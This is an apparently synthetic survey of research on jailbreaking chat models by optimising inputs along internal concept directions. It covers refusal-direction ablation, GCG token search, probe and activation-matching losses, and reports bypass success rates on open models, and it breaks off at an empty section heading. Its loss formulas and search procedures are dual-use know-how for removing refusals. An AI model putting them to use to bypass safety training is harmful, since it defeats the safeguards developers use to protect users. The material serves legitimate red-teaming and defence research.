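# Optimising inputs along internal concept directions for red-teaming and adversarial attack

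## Background: concept directions and gradient search over text

Red-teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it misbehave, ideally before an attacker finds them. An adversarial attack is the same search done with intent to harm, and it uses largely the same methods. Most automated methods score a candidate input by the model's reply. They use an output objective, which means they search for inputs that make a chosen output likely, such as an agreeing first sentence in answer to a request that the model ought to decline.

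A newer family of methods scores the candidate by the model's internal activations instead. Some concepts, such as "this request should be refused", correspond to directions in the model's activations, and a search can look for text that moves the activations along such a direction. Defenders want to know whether this kind of search finds failures that testing by outputs would miss. The method combines two older ideas, that a concept can correspond to a direction and that a gradient can guide a search over text even though text is discrete.

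### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer, as Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes it, has an attention part that moves information between token positions and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, that works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. Write $h$ for the vector at one position as it enters a layer, $a$ for what attention adds to it, and $m$ for what the MLP then adds after reading $h + a$. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the next layer receives

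$$h_{\text{next}} = h + a + m$$

An activation is the value, at one layer and one token position, of the running sum that a model's layers add to. It is typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Because each layer adds to the sum instead of overwriting it, a change at a middle layer carries forward to every later layer. Editing activations can therefore steer a model without changing the input text.

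Chat models also wrap the user's message in a template of extra tokens that mark where the message ends and where the reply should start. The closing template tokens are a convenient place to measure the model's activations, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

Researchers who work with concept directions assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept occupies a line in activation space, so moving an activation one way along the line strengthens the concept and moving it the other way weakens it. Nobody has shown that this holds for every concept, but the evidence for refusal is unusually direct.

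### The refusal direction

That evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded its activations at the closing template tokens. For each layer and each of those positions they took the mean over the harmful set $H$, the mean over the harmless set $B$, and the difference between the two:

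$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h(t)$$

This step needs no training and no example of a harmful answer, and it yields one candidate vector for each pair of layer and position. The team tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and picked the one whose removal most reduced refusals. The chosen vector also had to cause refusals when added and barely change the model's predictions on harmless requests when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might represent only the first word of a refusal.

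Scaled to length one, the vector becomes a unit direction $d$. The projection of an activation $h$ on it is the dot product $d \cdot h$, and directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of $d$:

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

For example, if $h = (3, 1)$ and the refusal direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection of $h$ on $d$ is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Ablation subtracts $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$ from $h$ and leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$. The projection of this remainder on $d$ is $0.864 - 0.864 = 0$, so ablation has removed the component along the refusal direction and left the perpendicular component unchanged.

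Arditi and colleagues made this edit at every layer and token position in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unedited, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models wrote unsafe answers. The team then tried the opposite edit on 100 harmless requests, adding $r$ at the layer it came from, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Both experiments are needed because ablation alone might only have broken something that refusal relies on, whereas addition shows that the direction is enough to cause refusal.

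When the team built the ablation permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to applying it at run time, scores on general knowledge and arithmetic changed little in most models. But every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions.

One set of results fits the paper's title less well. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviours, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 22.6% of the time with its default one. The rates for Llama-2 70B were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, at 74.8% and 79.2%. So, at least in the Llama-2 family, a paragraph of safety instructions still prevents many harmful answers after the refusal direction has been removed, which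 suggests that something besides this direction contributes to refusal.

Later work also suggests that the single direction is very effective for controlling refusal but is probably not the whole mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds cluster together, apart from refusals due to inability or an underspecified request. Steering along any of these directions still produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, and ablation leaves several refusal components behind. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the difference-of-means method to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the small change that the two groups are prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. It checks the resulting direction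 by adding and removing it. Arditi and colleagues called their own work an existence proof and warned that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, pointed out that harmless prompts need not have a projection near zero on the refusal direction. In early small-scale trials, they also saw the model's performance degrade when they set the refusal component to zero. They set it to the harmless average instead. If that average were 0.5 in the example above, the edited activation would be $(1.74, -0.68)$ rather than $(1.44, -1.08)$. Anyone using a search to remove refusal has to choose whether to aim for zero or the harmless average.

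Text can also move the projection, without direct edits. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string that bypasses refusal when appended to a request, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered the refusal component to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Yu and colleagues tested three models and four kinds of attack: an optimised suffix, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. All four shifted activations against the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. When the team reset the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

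The reset is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even questions about yoga. The reset would therefore probably restore refusal however the attack worked. The similar shifts are better evidence that lowering this projection is part of how jailbreaks work. In all these cases, the projection fell as a side effect of an attack with another goal. Lowering it deliberately requires searching over text, which is difficult.

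### Searching over text

An image can be changed gradually, by making pixels slightly brighter or darker to improve a score. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each input number, so it shows the best direction to adjust every pixel at once, and many tiny steps add up to a successful attack. Text can't be changed in tiny steps because it is made of discrete tokens, and no token lies, for example, a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

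One way round this is to treat the embeddings as free vectors, which Akar calls soft tokens, follow the gradient, and then round each vector to the nearest real token. The best point usually lies between tokens, so rounding loses much of what the search has gained. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) call this loss the "projection gap" (it has nothing to do with projection on a concept direction). They narrow the gap by starting with soft tokens and hardening them gradually.

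The opposite extreme is to test every possible single-token swap by running the model on it. With a ten-token suffix and a 30,000-token vocabulary, each step of the search takes about 300,000 runs.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to estimate the effects of token swaps without testing each one. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at the token's own entry and zeros everywhere else. Looking up an embedding is then the same as multiplying this vector by a matrix. This operation is differentiable, so a single backward pass through the model gives a slope for every vocabulary entry at every position. The estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is the slope for $b$ minus the slope for $a$. The attacks targeted text classifiers, mostly character-level ones. In one example, changing the last letter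 of "mood" to a P changed the predicted label of a news story from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this estimate into an effective attack on chat models. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix. At each step, it computes the slopes and uses them only to shortlist the most promising tokens for each position. It then draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model forward on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss.

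An example with invented numbers shows why the test matters. Suppose we want to lower the projection from before, which is now 2.6, and have two candidate swaps. One puts "harbour" into the suffix and the other puts in "seven". The gradient predicts a change of −1.5 for "harbour" and −0.9 for "seven", so choosing by gradient alone would select "harbour". But the forward pass gives a change of −0.2 for "harbour" and −1.1 for "seven", so GCG keeps "seven" and the projection falls to 1.5.

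Errors of this size are to be expected because the estimate uses a linear approximation between the current token and the new one, and the model's response is nonlinear. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds a more specific reason. The ranking multiplies a swap's alignment with the gradient by the distance it moves in embedding space, so a distant token can score well because of its distance even if it is poorly aligned with the gradient.

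How much the gradient helps is an open question, but it may help less than expected. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) optimised text to activate sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, which are directions obtained without labels by decomposing activations into sparsely active parts. Among the shortlisted swaps that improved the score, tokens with a high gradient ranking were hardly more common than tokens with a low one, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimisers with equal computing budgets on four recent open models, all with an output objective. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, behind two of its own variants at about 3 and 3.5. A method that replaces the gradient with random numbers but still tests the candidate swaps ranked about 5, which was not statistically distinguishable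 from GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also does without the exact gradient, replacing it with a learned estimate that takes less compute and keeping the forward-pass test unchanged.

In 2023, GCG greatly outperformed earlier methods. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, uses the same kind of gradient but chooses one token position in advance at each step, and it succeeded for 25% and 3%. Two methods that work through continuous embeddings scored zero on both models. Many variants of GCG followed, and by 2026 their invention was partly automated. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents wrote optimisers that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

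GCG does not depend on a particular loss. Zou and colleagues used an output objective, the improbability of an agreeing opening sentence. Replacing it with the projection on the refusal direction, or with any of the other internal objectives that researchers have tried, only changes where the backward pass starts, which is then a middle layer instead of the output.

### Which gradient?

Concept directions and gradients also meet in an older technique that is easy to confuse with this one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, for image classifiers. They trained a small linear classifier (a probe, in current usage) to tell activations on pictures of, say, striped things from activations on random pictures, and took the vector at right angles to its boundary as the concept direction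 $v$. Then they measured how sensitive an output was to that concept. If $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $g$ maps activations to the score for "zebra", the sensitivity is

$$\nabla g(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive value.

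An internal attack needs a different derivative:

$$\nabla_x \,\big(d \cdot f(x)\big)$$

The attack's gradient measures how the concept score changes with the input, whereas TCAV measures how the output changes with the concept. Neither effect implies the other. An output can be very sensitive to a direction along which no realistic input moves the activations, and an input can move the activations far along a direction without affecting what the model does. An internal attack needs both links to hold, but it optimises only the link from input to concept. It assumes the link from concept to output, usually based on an experiment with activation edits like the one on the 13 chat models.

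Kim and colleagues also searched for inputs that activate a given concept vector, as a check. Starting from a random image, they adjusted pixels to activate the vectors for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky", and the resulting patterns resembled those things. They could make these adjustments in small steps because pixel values are continuous.

### Access, judges and coverage

Everything above assumes white-box access, meaning that whoever runs the search can see the model's weights and compute with them. Some services return only next-token probabilities, and others return only text. A search with an output objective can work with weaker access, as the gradient-free optimiser in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif illustrates. A search with an internal objective needs the model's activations even if it uses no gradients, because the score it minimises is computed from them.

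Searching for text is still useful to attackers and testers who hold the weights, even though they could ablate the refusal direction outright. An attacker's edit works only on the edited copy, whereas text can be used anywhere. Akar stresses that the search requires access to the model's internals, but the finished suffix can be typed into a chat window. The suffix may or may not work on a different model. Text matters to testers because it is what users send. An activation edit may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, and a failure found there may not be worth fixing.

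Researchers evaluate attacks with a judge, which is a rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of test requests whose responses the judge counts as successes. The strictest judge requires an exact match with a target string. A looser one accepts any reply that lacks stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Trained classifiers, such as Llama Guard 2 or the one that comes with HarmBench, check for harmful content, while StrongREJECT scores how harmful a response is. People can also read the responses, as Zou and colleagues did when it was unclear whether a reply was a real attempt to comply.

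These judges measure different things. Arditi and colleagues used a phrase list and Llama Guard 2 side by side and printed cases where the results differed. An edited Llama-3 70B, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. The phrase list did not count this as a refusal, but the answer was harmless. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal, which a phrase list would count, and then complied. The choice of judge matters more than usual for attacks on the refusal direction, because a phrase list detects exactly the behaviour that such an attack suppresses, and a model can stop apologising without saying anything useful to an attacker. The difference between judges can be large enough to change a paper's main result, and Akar attributes a failure to reproduce another method's reported success rates to the judge.

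Even with a perfect judge, a defender needs to know more than the success rate. Coverage is the share of a model's distinct ways of failing that a test method finds within a given budget. Suppose a model has ten ways of failing, and two methods are tested with the same budget and the same 100 harmful requests. Method A succeeds on 80 requests, all through the same failure, while method B succeeds on 40 through five different failures. A has twice B's success rate, but its coverage is only 10%, compared with 50% for B. If the developer fixes the one failure that A found, all 80 of its attacks stop working, but the model still has nine failures that A didn't find.

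Papers often report success rates but rarely report coverage, because nobody knows how many faults a real model has. Researchers can set that number by planting faults, as in work on backdoors, but the faults they study are then artificial. The search budget also matters, because a single run is a poor sample of what a method can find. When Cardoso and colleagues reran GCG from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the strongest activation seen in ordinary text.

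The four kinds of attack that Yu and colleagues compared are worded very differently. For example, one adds strings of odd tokens, while another paraphrases politely. But if attacks are classified by their effect on the refusal direction instead of their wording, these four may be closer to one way of failing.

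## What the search optimises: the main internal objectives

GCG can minimise any number that varies smoothly with a model's activations, so designing an internal attack is mostly a matter of choosing the number. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, give a general form. The designer picks some layers, picks a target region $E_k$ of activation space at each one, and searches for text $x$ that minimises a weighted sum of distances to those regions:

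$$L(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k \, D_k\big(h_k(x),\, E_k\big)$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the activation at layer $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on that layer. Most internal objectives fit this form but use different regions and distance measures. These choices determine which changes count as progress in the search, and some of those changes have little to do with refusal.

### Projection and cosine

The simplest target is a refusal component of zero. Cakar and colleagues square the projection on the refusal direction $d$:

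$$L = (d \cdot h)^2$$

They also tried the plain projection, $L = d \cdot h$, which has no minimum. This loss keeps falling as the text pushes the activation further from refusal, so minimising it is like subtracting more and more of the direction. The squared loss is lowest at a projection of zero and equally high at −2.6 and 2.6, so minimising it is like ablating the direction. To aim for the average of harmless requests instead, as Yu and colleagues did in their edits, a designer would use $(d \cdot h - c)^2$, where $c$ is the average projection for those requests.

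Another option is to lower the cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. Akar gives the version in the published code of Winninger and colleagues:

$$L = \sum_k \big(\cos(h_k, d_k) + \alpha_k\big)^2$$

In this formula $\alpha_k$ is a target instead of a weight. The search aims for a cosine of $-\alpha_k$ at each layer, so that the activation points away from refusal.

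A change to the activation can lower one measure and leave the other unchanged. The activation $h = (3, 1)$ from the earlier example has length 3.16 and a projection of 2.6 on $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, so its cosine with $d$ is 0.82. Halving $h$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$ reduces the projection to 1.3, but the cosine stays at 0.82 because the length halves too. This is a big improvement under a projection loss but no improvement under a cosine loss. Adding three units at right angles to $d$ to the original $h$ gives $(5.4, -0.8)$, which lowers the cosine to 0.48 even though the projection, which measures the refusal component, stays at 2.6.

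There is a good case for using the cosine. Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer receives it, so the next layer gets nearly the same input from $(1.5, 0.5)$ as from $(3, 1)$. A search that lowered the projection only by shrinking the activation would therefore achieve little. The argument is not conclusive, because each layer adds its output to the unscaled activation, and that output has more effect when the activation is short.

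### Crossing a probe's boundary

Winninger and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless rewordings of them. A probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives the label "harmful" a probability $p(h) = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, and the loss at one layer is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p(h)\big)$$

The search looks for text that the probe would classify as harmless. This loss flattens once the activation is well past the boundary on the harmless side. If $w = d$ and $b = 0$, the loss is 2.67 at a projection of 2.6 and 0.07 at −2.6, so moving further to −5.2 lowers it by less than 0.07. In a sum over several layers, the gradient therefore comes mainly from layers where the activation is still on the harmful side.

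A linear probe's score is just a projection on $w$ plus a constant. Whether the probe sets a different target from the difference of means $r$ depends mostly on whether $w$ and $r$ point the same way. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves a result for an idealised case, in which both classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how widely each cloud spreads in every direction). Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, then finds

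$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} r$$

The probe's direction $w$ is the difference of means $r$, adjusted to give less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot, since a difference there is hard to tell from noise. The two point the same way if each class varies equally in all directions or if $r$ lies along a principal axis of the classes' variation, and otherwise they differ. For example, suppose $r$ points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and each class has four times as much variance in the first coordinate as in the second. Then $w$ is proportional to $(0.15, 0.8)$, and its cosine with $r$ is 0.90.

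Real activations aren't Gaussian, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) predicts that trained probes will deviate more from this formula when classes are hard to separate. But measured directions often agree well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared directions from logistic regression and the difference of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

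Harmful and harmless requests are easy to separate. Winninger and colleagues' probes were more than 95% accurate as early as the third layer. The team also found that $w$ was close to the refusal direction and $b$ was close to zero. Although the two objectives therefore had nearly the same target, the probe objective bypassed refusal more often in three of four models. The team could not explain this, but suggested that they may have chosen a poor loss for the refusal-direction objective.

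When the directions differ, the one that best detects a concept may not be the best one to optimise. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from the covariance-adjusted one to $r$, both as probes and as activation edits. They scaled the edits so that each disturbed predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for editing was closer to $r$ than the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The study did not cover refusal or searches over text, but it is a reason to prefer the difference of means when the classes overlap.

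### Matching an edited activation

An objective can also specify the whole activation instead of one component. Akar's method, ActGCG, adds a steering vector $v$ (a concept direction scaled for use in an edit) to the activations at the closing template tokens and records the result. It then searches for a suffix that produces the same activations with no edit. If $h^*$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit, the loss at one layer and position is

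$$L = \lVert h(x) - (h^* + \alpha v) \rVert^2$$

and Akar sums it over several layers and positions. By Pythagoras's theorem, this squared distance splits into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it, marked $\perp$. Putting an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the right-angle part gives a formula that covers several of these methods:

$$L = (d \cdot h - c)^2 + \beta\, \lVert h_\perp - h^*_\perp \rVert^2$$

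Here $c$ is the projection that the edit would produce. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Akar's loss, and setting both $\beta$ and $c$ to zero gives the squared projection. Winninger and colleagues describe a loss with both parts but found that the perpendicular part contributed little.

That part can reverse the ranking of candidates. Suppose the edit is ablation, which turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1.44, -1.08)$, and a suffix produces $(4.8, -3.6)$. The suffix's projection is zero, so the squared-projection loss is at its minimum. But its squared distance from the target is 17.64, compared with 6.76 for the original activation, so the suffix scores worse than no attack under the matching loss.

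Some of the right-angle part represents the content of the request, and penalising changes to it is sensible because an attack that destroys this content gets an answer to a different question. Hu and Wang (2024), in *DROJ*, penalised changes outside the few dimensions of their fitted refusal score for this reason. But any suffix also changes an activation in many harmless ways, and a strict matching loss penalises all of them. In a space of several thousand dimensions, these harmless changes could easily outweigh the single component that the attacker cares about.

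The target activations can come from another model. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. They then searched for prompts that made the original model's activations match the copy's while both processed the opening of the copy's answer. This objective doesn't assume that refusal is a single direction, but it requires extra training and a sample answer.

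### Which activations, and how many?

A model with 32 layers reading 50 tokens has 1,600 activations, and a loss can cover anywhere from one to all of them. Cakar and colleagues compared losses based on squared projections at a single layer and position, at one layer across all positions, at one position across all layers, and at all layers and positions. The widest loss suppressed refusal phrases most often, although stricter judges found few harmful answers with any version. The team suggests that refusal may be spread across the model, or that a wide loss may give the search a more informative gradient. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that refusal is distributed.

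Some terms in a wide loss are constant, because a language model reads from left to right and a suffix cannot affect the activations of tokens before it. The loss also includes the suffix's own tokens, so the search can lower the average by choosing tokens with a small refusal component, whether or not the closing tokens change. Cakar and colleagues also used one direction, taken from a middle layer, at every layer. In the small models that Winninger and colleagues studied, the refusal directions of the later layers were nearly parallel, but those of the early layers were less consistent, so the projection in early layers may be a poor measure of refusal.

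Targeting too few layers can also fail, because a low projection at one layer doesn't guarantee a low projection at the next. Winninger and colleagues targeted a single layer about a third of the way through a 16-layer Llama model. The search reached its target, and the probe at that layer classified the requests as harmless. But within a few layers the activations had drifted back to the harmful side, and the model refused every time. When they added a second target near the end of the model, about half of the attempts succeeded. With a third target between the two, all of them did.

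An internal objective can also be one term in a larger loss. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add it to the usual output objective for a request $q$, suffix $x$ and target answer $y$:

$$L = -(1 - \beta) \log p(y \mid q, x) + \beta \sum_h (d \cdot h)^2$$

In the method, called IRIS, the sum covers the activations of the last input token at all layers. A $\beta$ of zero gives an ordinary GCG attack, and a $\beta$ of one a purely internal one. An intermediate value worked best among those the team tried. For $y$ they used the answer the model gives when directional ablation stops it from refusing, reasoning that a model should be easier to push towards something it would naturally write.

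The best $\beta$ for one model is little help in choosing $\beta$ for another, because the two terms have different units and only the log-probabilities are comparable between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Activation vectors also tend to be longer in later layers, so an unweighted sum of squared projections mostly reflects those layers. Using cosines instead of projections avoids both problems.

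### Raising a neuron or latent

All the attacks so far reduce the activation of a known concept. An older use of the same search is to increase the activation of an unknown one, to learn what it responds to. In the mid-2010s, image-model researchers used gradients to synthesise pictures that strongly activated a chosen neuron, a technique called feature visualisation. Attempts to do the same for language models with continuous embeddings mostly failed at the rounding step. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) made the technique work for language models by building on GCG.

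The objective can be a neuron, an arbitrary direction or a sparse autoencoder latent. For a latent with weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the search maximises

$$f_i(h) = \phi(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where the function $\phi$ sets low values to zero. A latent is therefore a projection with a threshold. Below the threshold its value is flat and has no gradient, so a search that starts there needs to use the value before $\phi$ instead. Cardoso and colleagues describe some latents as needles in a haystack, since only one token in the vocabulary may activate them.

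Maximising activation alone usually produces gibberish. The method that Thompson and colleagues devised, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), adds a fluency penalty. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

The second term is the average log-probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. It is always negative, and more negative for text that is less predictable to the model. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for more natural text.

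The right $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so EPO tries many values at once, keeping a population of prompts with one for each $\lambda$. At each step it generates variants of every prompt using GCG's token swaps, pools them, and keeps the best-scoring variant for each $\lambda$. Every so often it discards all but one prompt and restarts from that one to avoid getting stuck. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

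The result is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, made up of prompts that no other prompt found beats on both activation and fluency. These are three points on the curve for a neuron in layer 17 of the model Pythia-12B:

| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 49 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and |
| 3.03 | 94 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
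| 3.54 | 3,596 | UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Ordinary passages of this length score around 40. The second prompt's 121 is one standard deviation above the average on the log scale, so the prompt is unusual but plausible text. The third prompt gains another 17% in activation but is nonsense.

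A similar trade-off appeared when Thompson and colleagues used EPO to move activations along random directions, 50 at each of seven layers. EPO's prompts moved activations further than the best match in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When the team kept only reasonably fluent prompts, the ordinary text did slightly better, so EPO's advantage on these directions came from its less fluent prompts.

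Testers want fluent prompts because users are more likely to send them and automated filters are less likely to flag them. But the penalty is only a proxy for fluency. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that it matched human ratings closely on a sample of prompts (a correlation of 0.94), but warned that very low surprise often means repetition. In Thompson and Sklar's attacks, the search repeated a single token dozens of times or found nonsense that one model rated as fluent, so they averaged the penalty over several models and penalised repetition separately.

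Fluency doesn't necessarily make a prompt more informative either. Cardoso and colleagues added the fluency penalty to GCG and found that larger penalty weights hindered the search. The penalty made no significant difference to how clearly three raters thought the prompts showed what a latent responds to, but prompts with higher activation tended to be clearer. GCG also reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of 486 latents, partly because it ran six independent searches while EPO spent the same effort on variants of a few similar prompts.

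EPO's other weakness is that it changes one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, swapping either one alone produces a non-word, and the search rejects that before making the second swap. Graham and colleagues tried having a language model periodically suggest rewritten prompts. They also tried keeping the tokens that contribute most to the activation and having a second model fill in the rest.

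### The case for internal objectives and its weak premise

An agreeing first sentence, the usual output objective, is a poor proxy for a harmful answer. Thompson and Sklar found cases where the loss was close to zero but the model wrote the agreeing sentence and then refused. Some of the optimised prompts contained part of the target sentence, which the model simply repeated. The target's exact wording also matters. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B was about 500 million times more likely to begin with "Here" than with "Sure", so a target sentence that begins with "Sure" makes the search unnecessarily hard.

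An internal objective needs no target sentence. Cakar and colleagues argue that it targets the mechanism of refusal rather than a symptom. They also expect it to generalise better to new requests, because the refusal direction is an average over many requests, while a target sentence is usually specific to one. It can also take less compute, since the forward pass can stop at the last layer used in the loss. Winninger and colleagues report that some of their attacks needed only the first third of the model. The saving shrinks if later layers undo the change, as they did in the 16-layer Llama, because the remedy was to add a target near the end, which makes the forward pass run further.

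All of this assumes that the direction causes the behaviour, and does so for the inputs the search will visit. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues offer their ablation and addition experiments as evidence that the direction causes refusal. But they edited activations from ordinary requests, not from optimised text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses the same kinds of edit only to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal works through it.

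Some evidence from text supports the premise. Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, report that suffixes which push activations harder against the refusal direction are more likely to work on other requests and models. But this correlation can break down once a search selects suffixes for how hard they push. A prompt can lower the projection by making the model comply or in some way unrelated to compliance, and the loss doesn't measure which.

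Both kinds occur in practice. Hu and Wang moved a Llama-2 model's activations away from refusal as intended, and the model stopped refusing, but it often just repeated the question. Winninger and colleagues trained their probes on harmful requests that heavily over-represented hacking. Many of the resulting prompts led models to start discussing bombs and then write a Python class named "Bomb".

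## Controlled tests of refusal bypass on open models

A fair test of an internal objective changes only the objective and keeps everything else the same: the model, the requests, the search method, the computing budget and the judge. Any difference in success then comes from the objective. Few published comparisons are this strict. Most introduce an internal objective together with a new way of editing the prompt, give the methods different computing budgets, or use a judge that doesn't reliably separate harmful answers from useless ones. Reported advantages range from very large to almost none, and these problems account for much of that range.

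### Subspace Rerouting against GCG

Subspace Rerouting, which steers activations into target regions, has the largest reported advantage. Winninger and colleagues compared their method with nanoGCG, an improved public implementation of GCG, on four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Both methods added a suffix to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Probe objective | Refusal-direction objective |
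|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% |

The probe objective succeeded on 80 to 91% of requests and GCG on 0 to 85%. A shortage of computing time doesn't explain the gap, since one GCG attempt took between 35 minutes and almost two hours, depending on the model, while some Subspace Rerouting attacks on the smallest Llama took 14 seconds. The table's 53% for GCG on Gemma is the share of requests on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, but only 20% of single attempts did. GCG never succeeded on Llama 3.2 3B, but with only 24 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 12%, still far below the probe objective's lowest rate of 80%.

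Winninger and colleagues also tried a variant that weakens the attention heads most responsible for refusal. It succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen, but targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well. Almost any disturbance of the input may be enough to jailbreak Qwen, so its results are of little use for comparing objectives. On the other three models, the attention variant succeeded on only 14 to 34% of requests, even with several attempts per request.

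The gap on the Llama and Gemma models is too large to be chance, but its size depends on what counted as success. The team discarded open refusals with a phrase list, had a language model score the remaining replies, and checked unclear cases by hand. They had found that a simpler judge, a safety classifier, makes errors in both directions, flagging a bank-hacking script that contained only placeholders and jokes and passing a structured plan for infiltrating a government agency.

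Even this more careful judging may have been lenient. In a 2026 bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar rescored the paper's outputs with the HarmBench classifier and found substantially lower success rates. Akar gives no figures and was describing the refusal-direction variant, so the finding doesn't show how far the 80 to 91% for probes would fall. Akar's own runs of the refusal-direction variant on Gemma 2 2B also suggest lower success rates, since only one of 22 replies was harmful even though none contained a refusal phrase.

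Some replies would be hard to score on any scale. Winninger and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.2 1B, asked for a plan to steal a car, replies in the voice of a storybook wizard. The reply includes a statement that theft is never acceptable, followed by the offer of a plan "much like a spell".

### When the model stops refusing but does not comply

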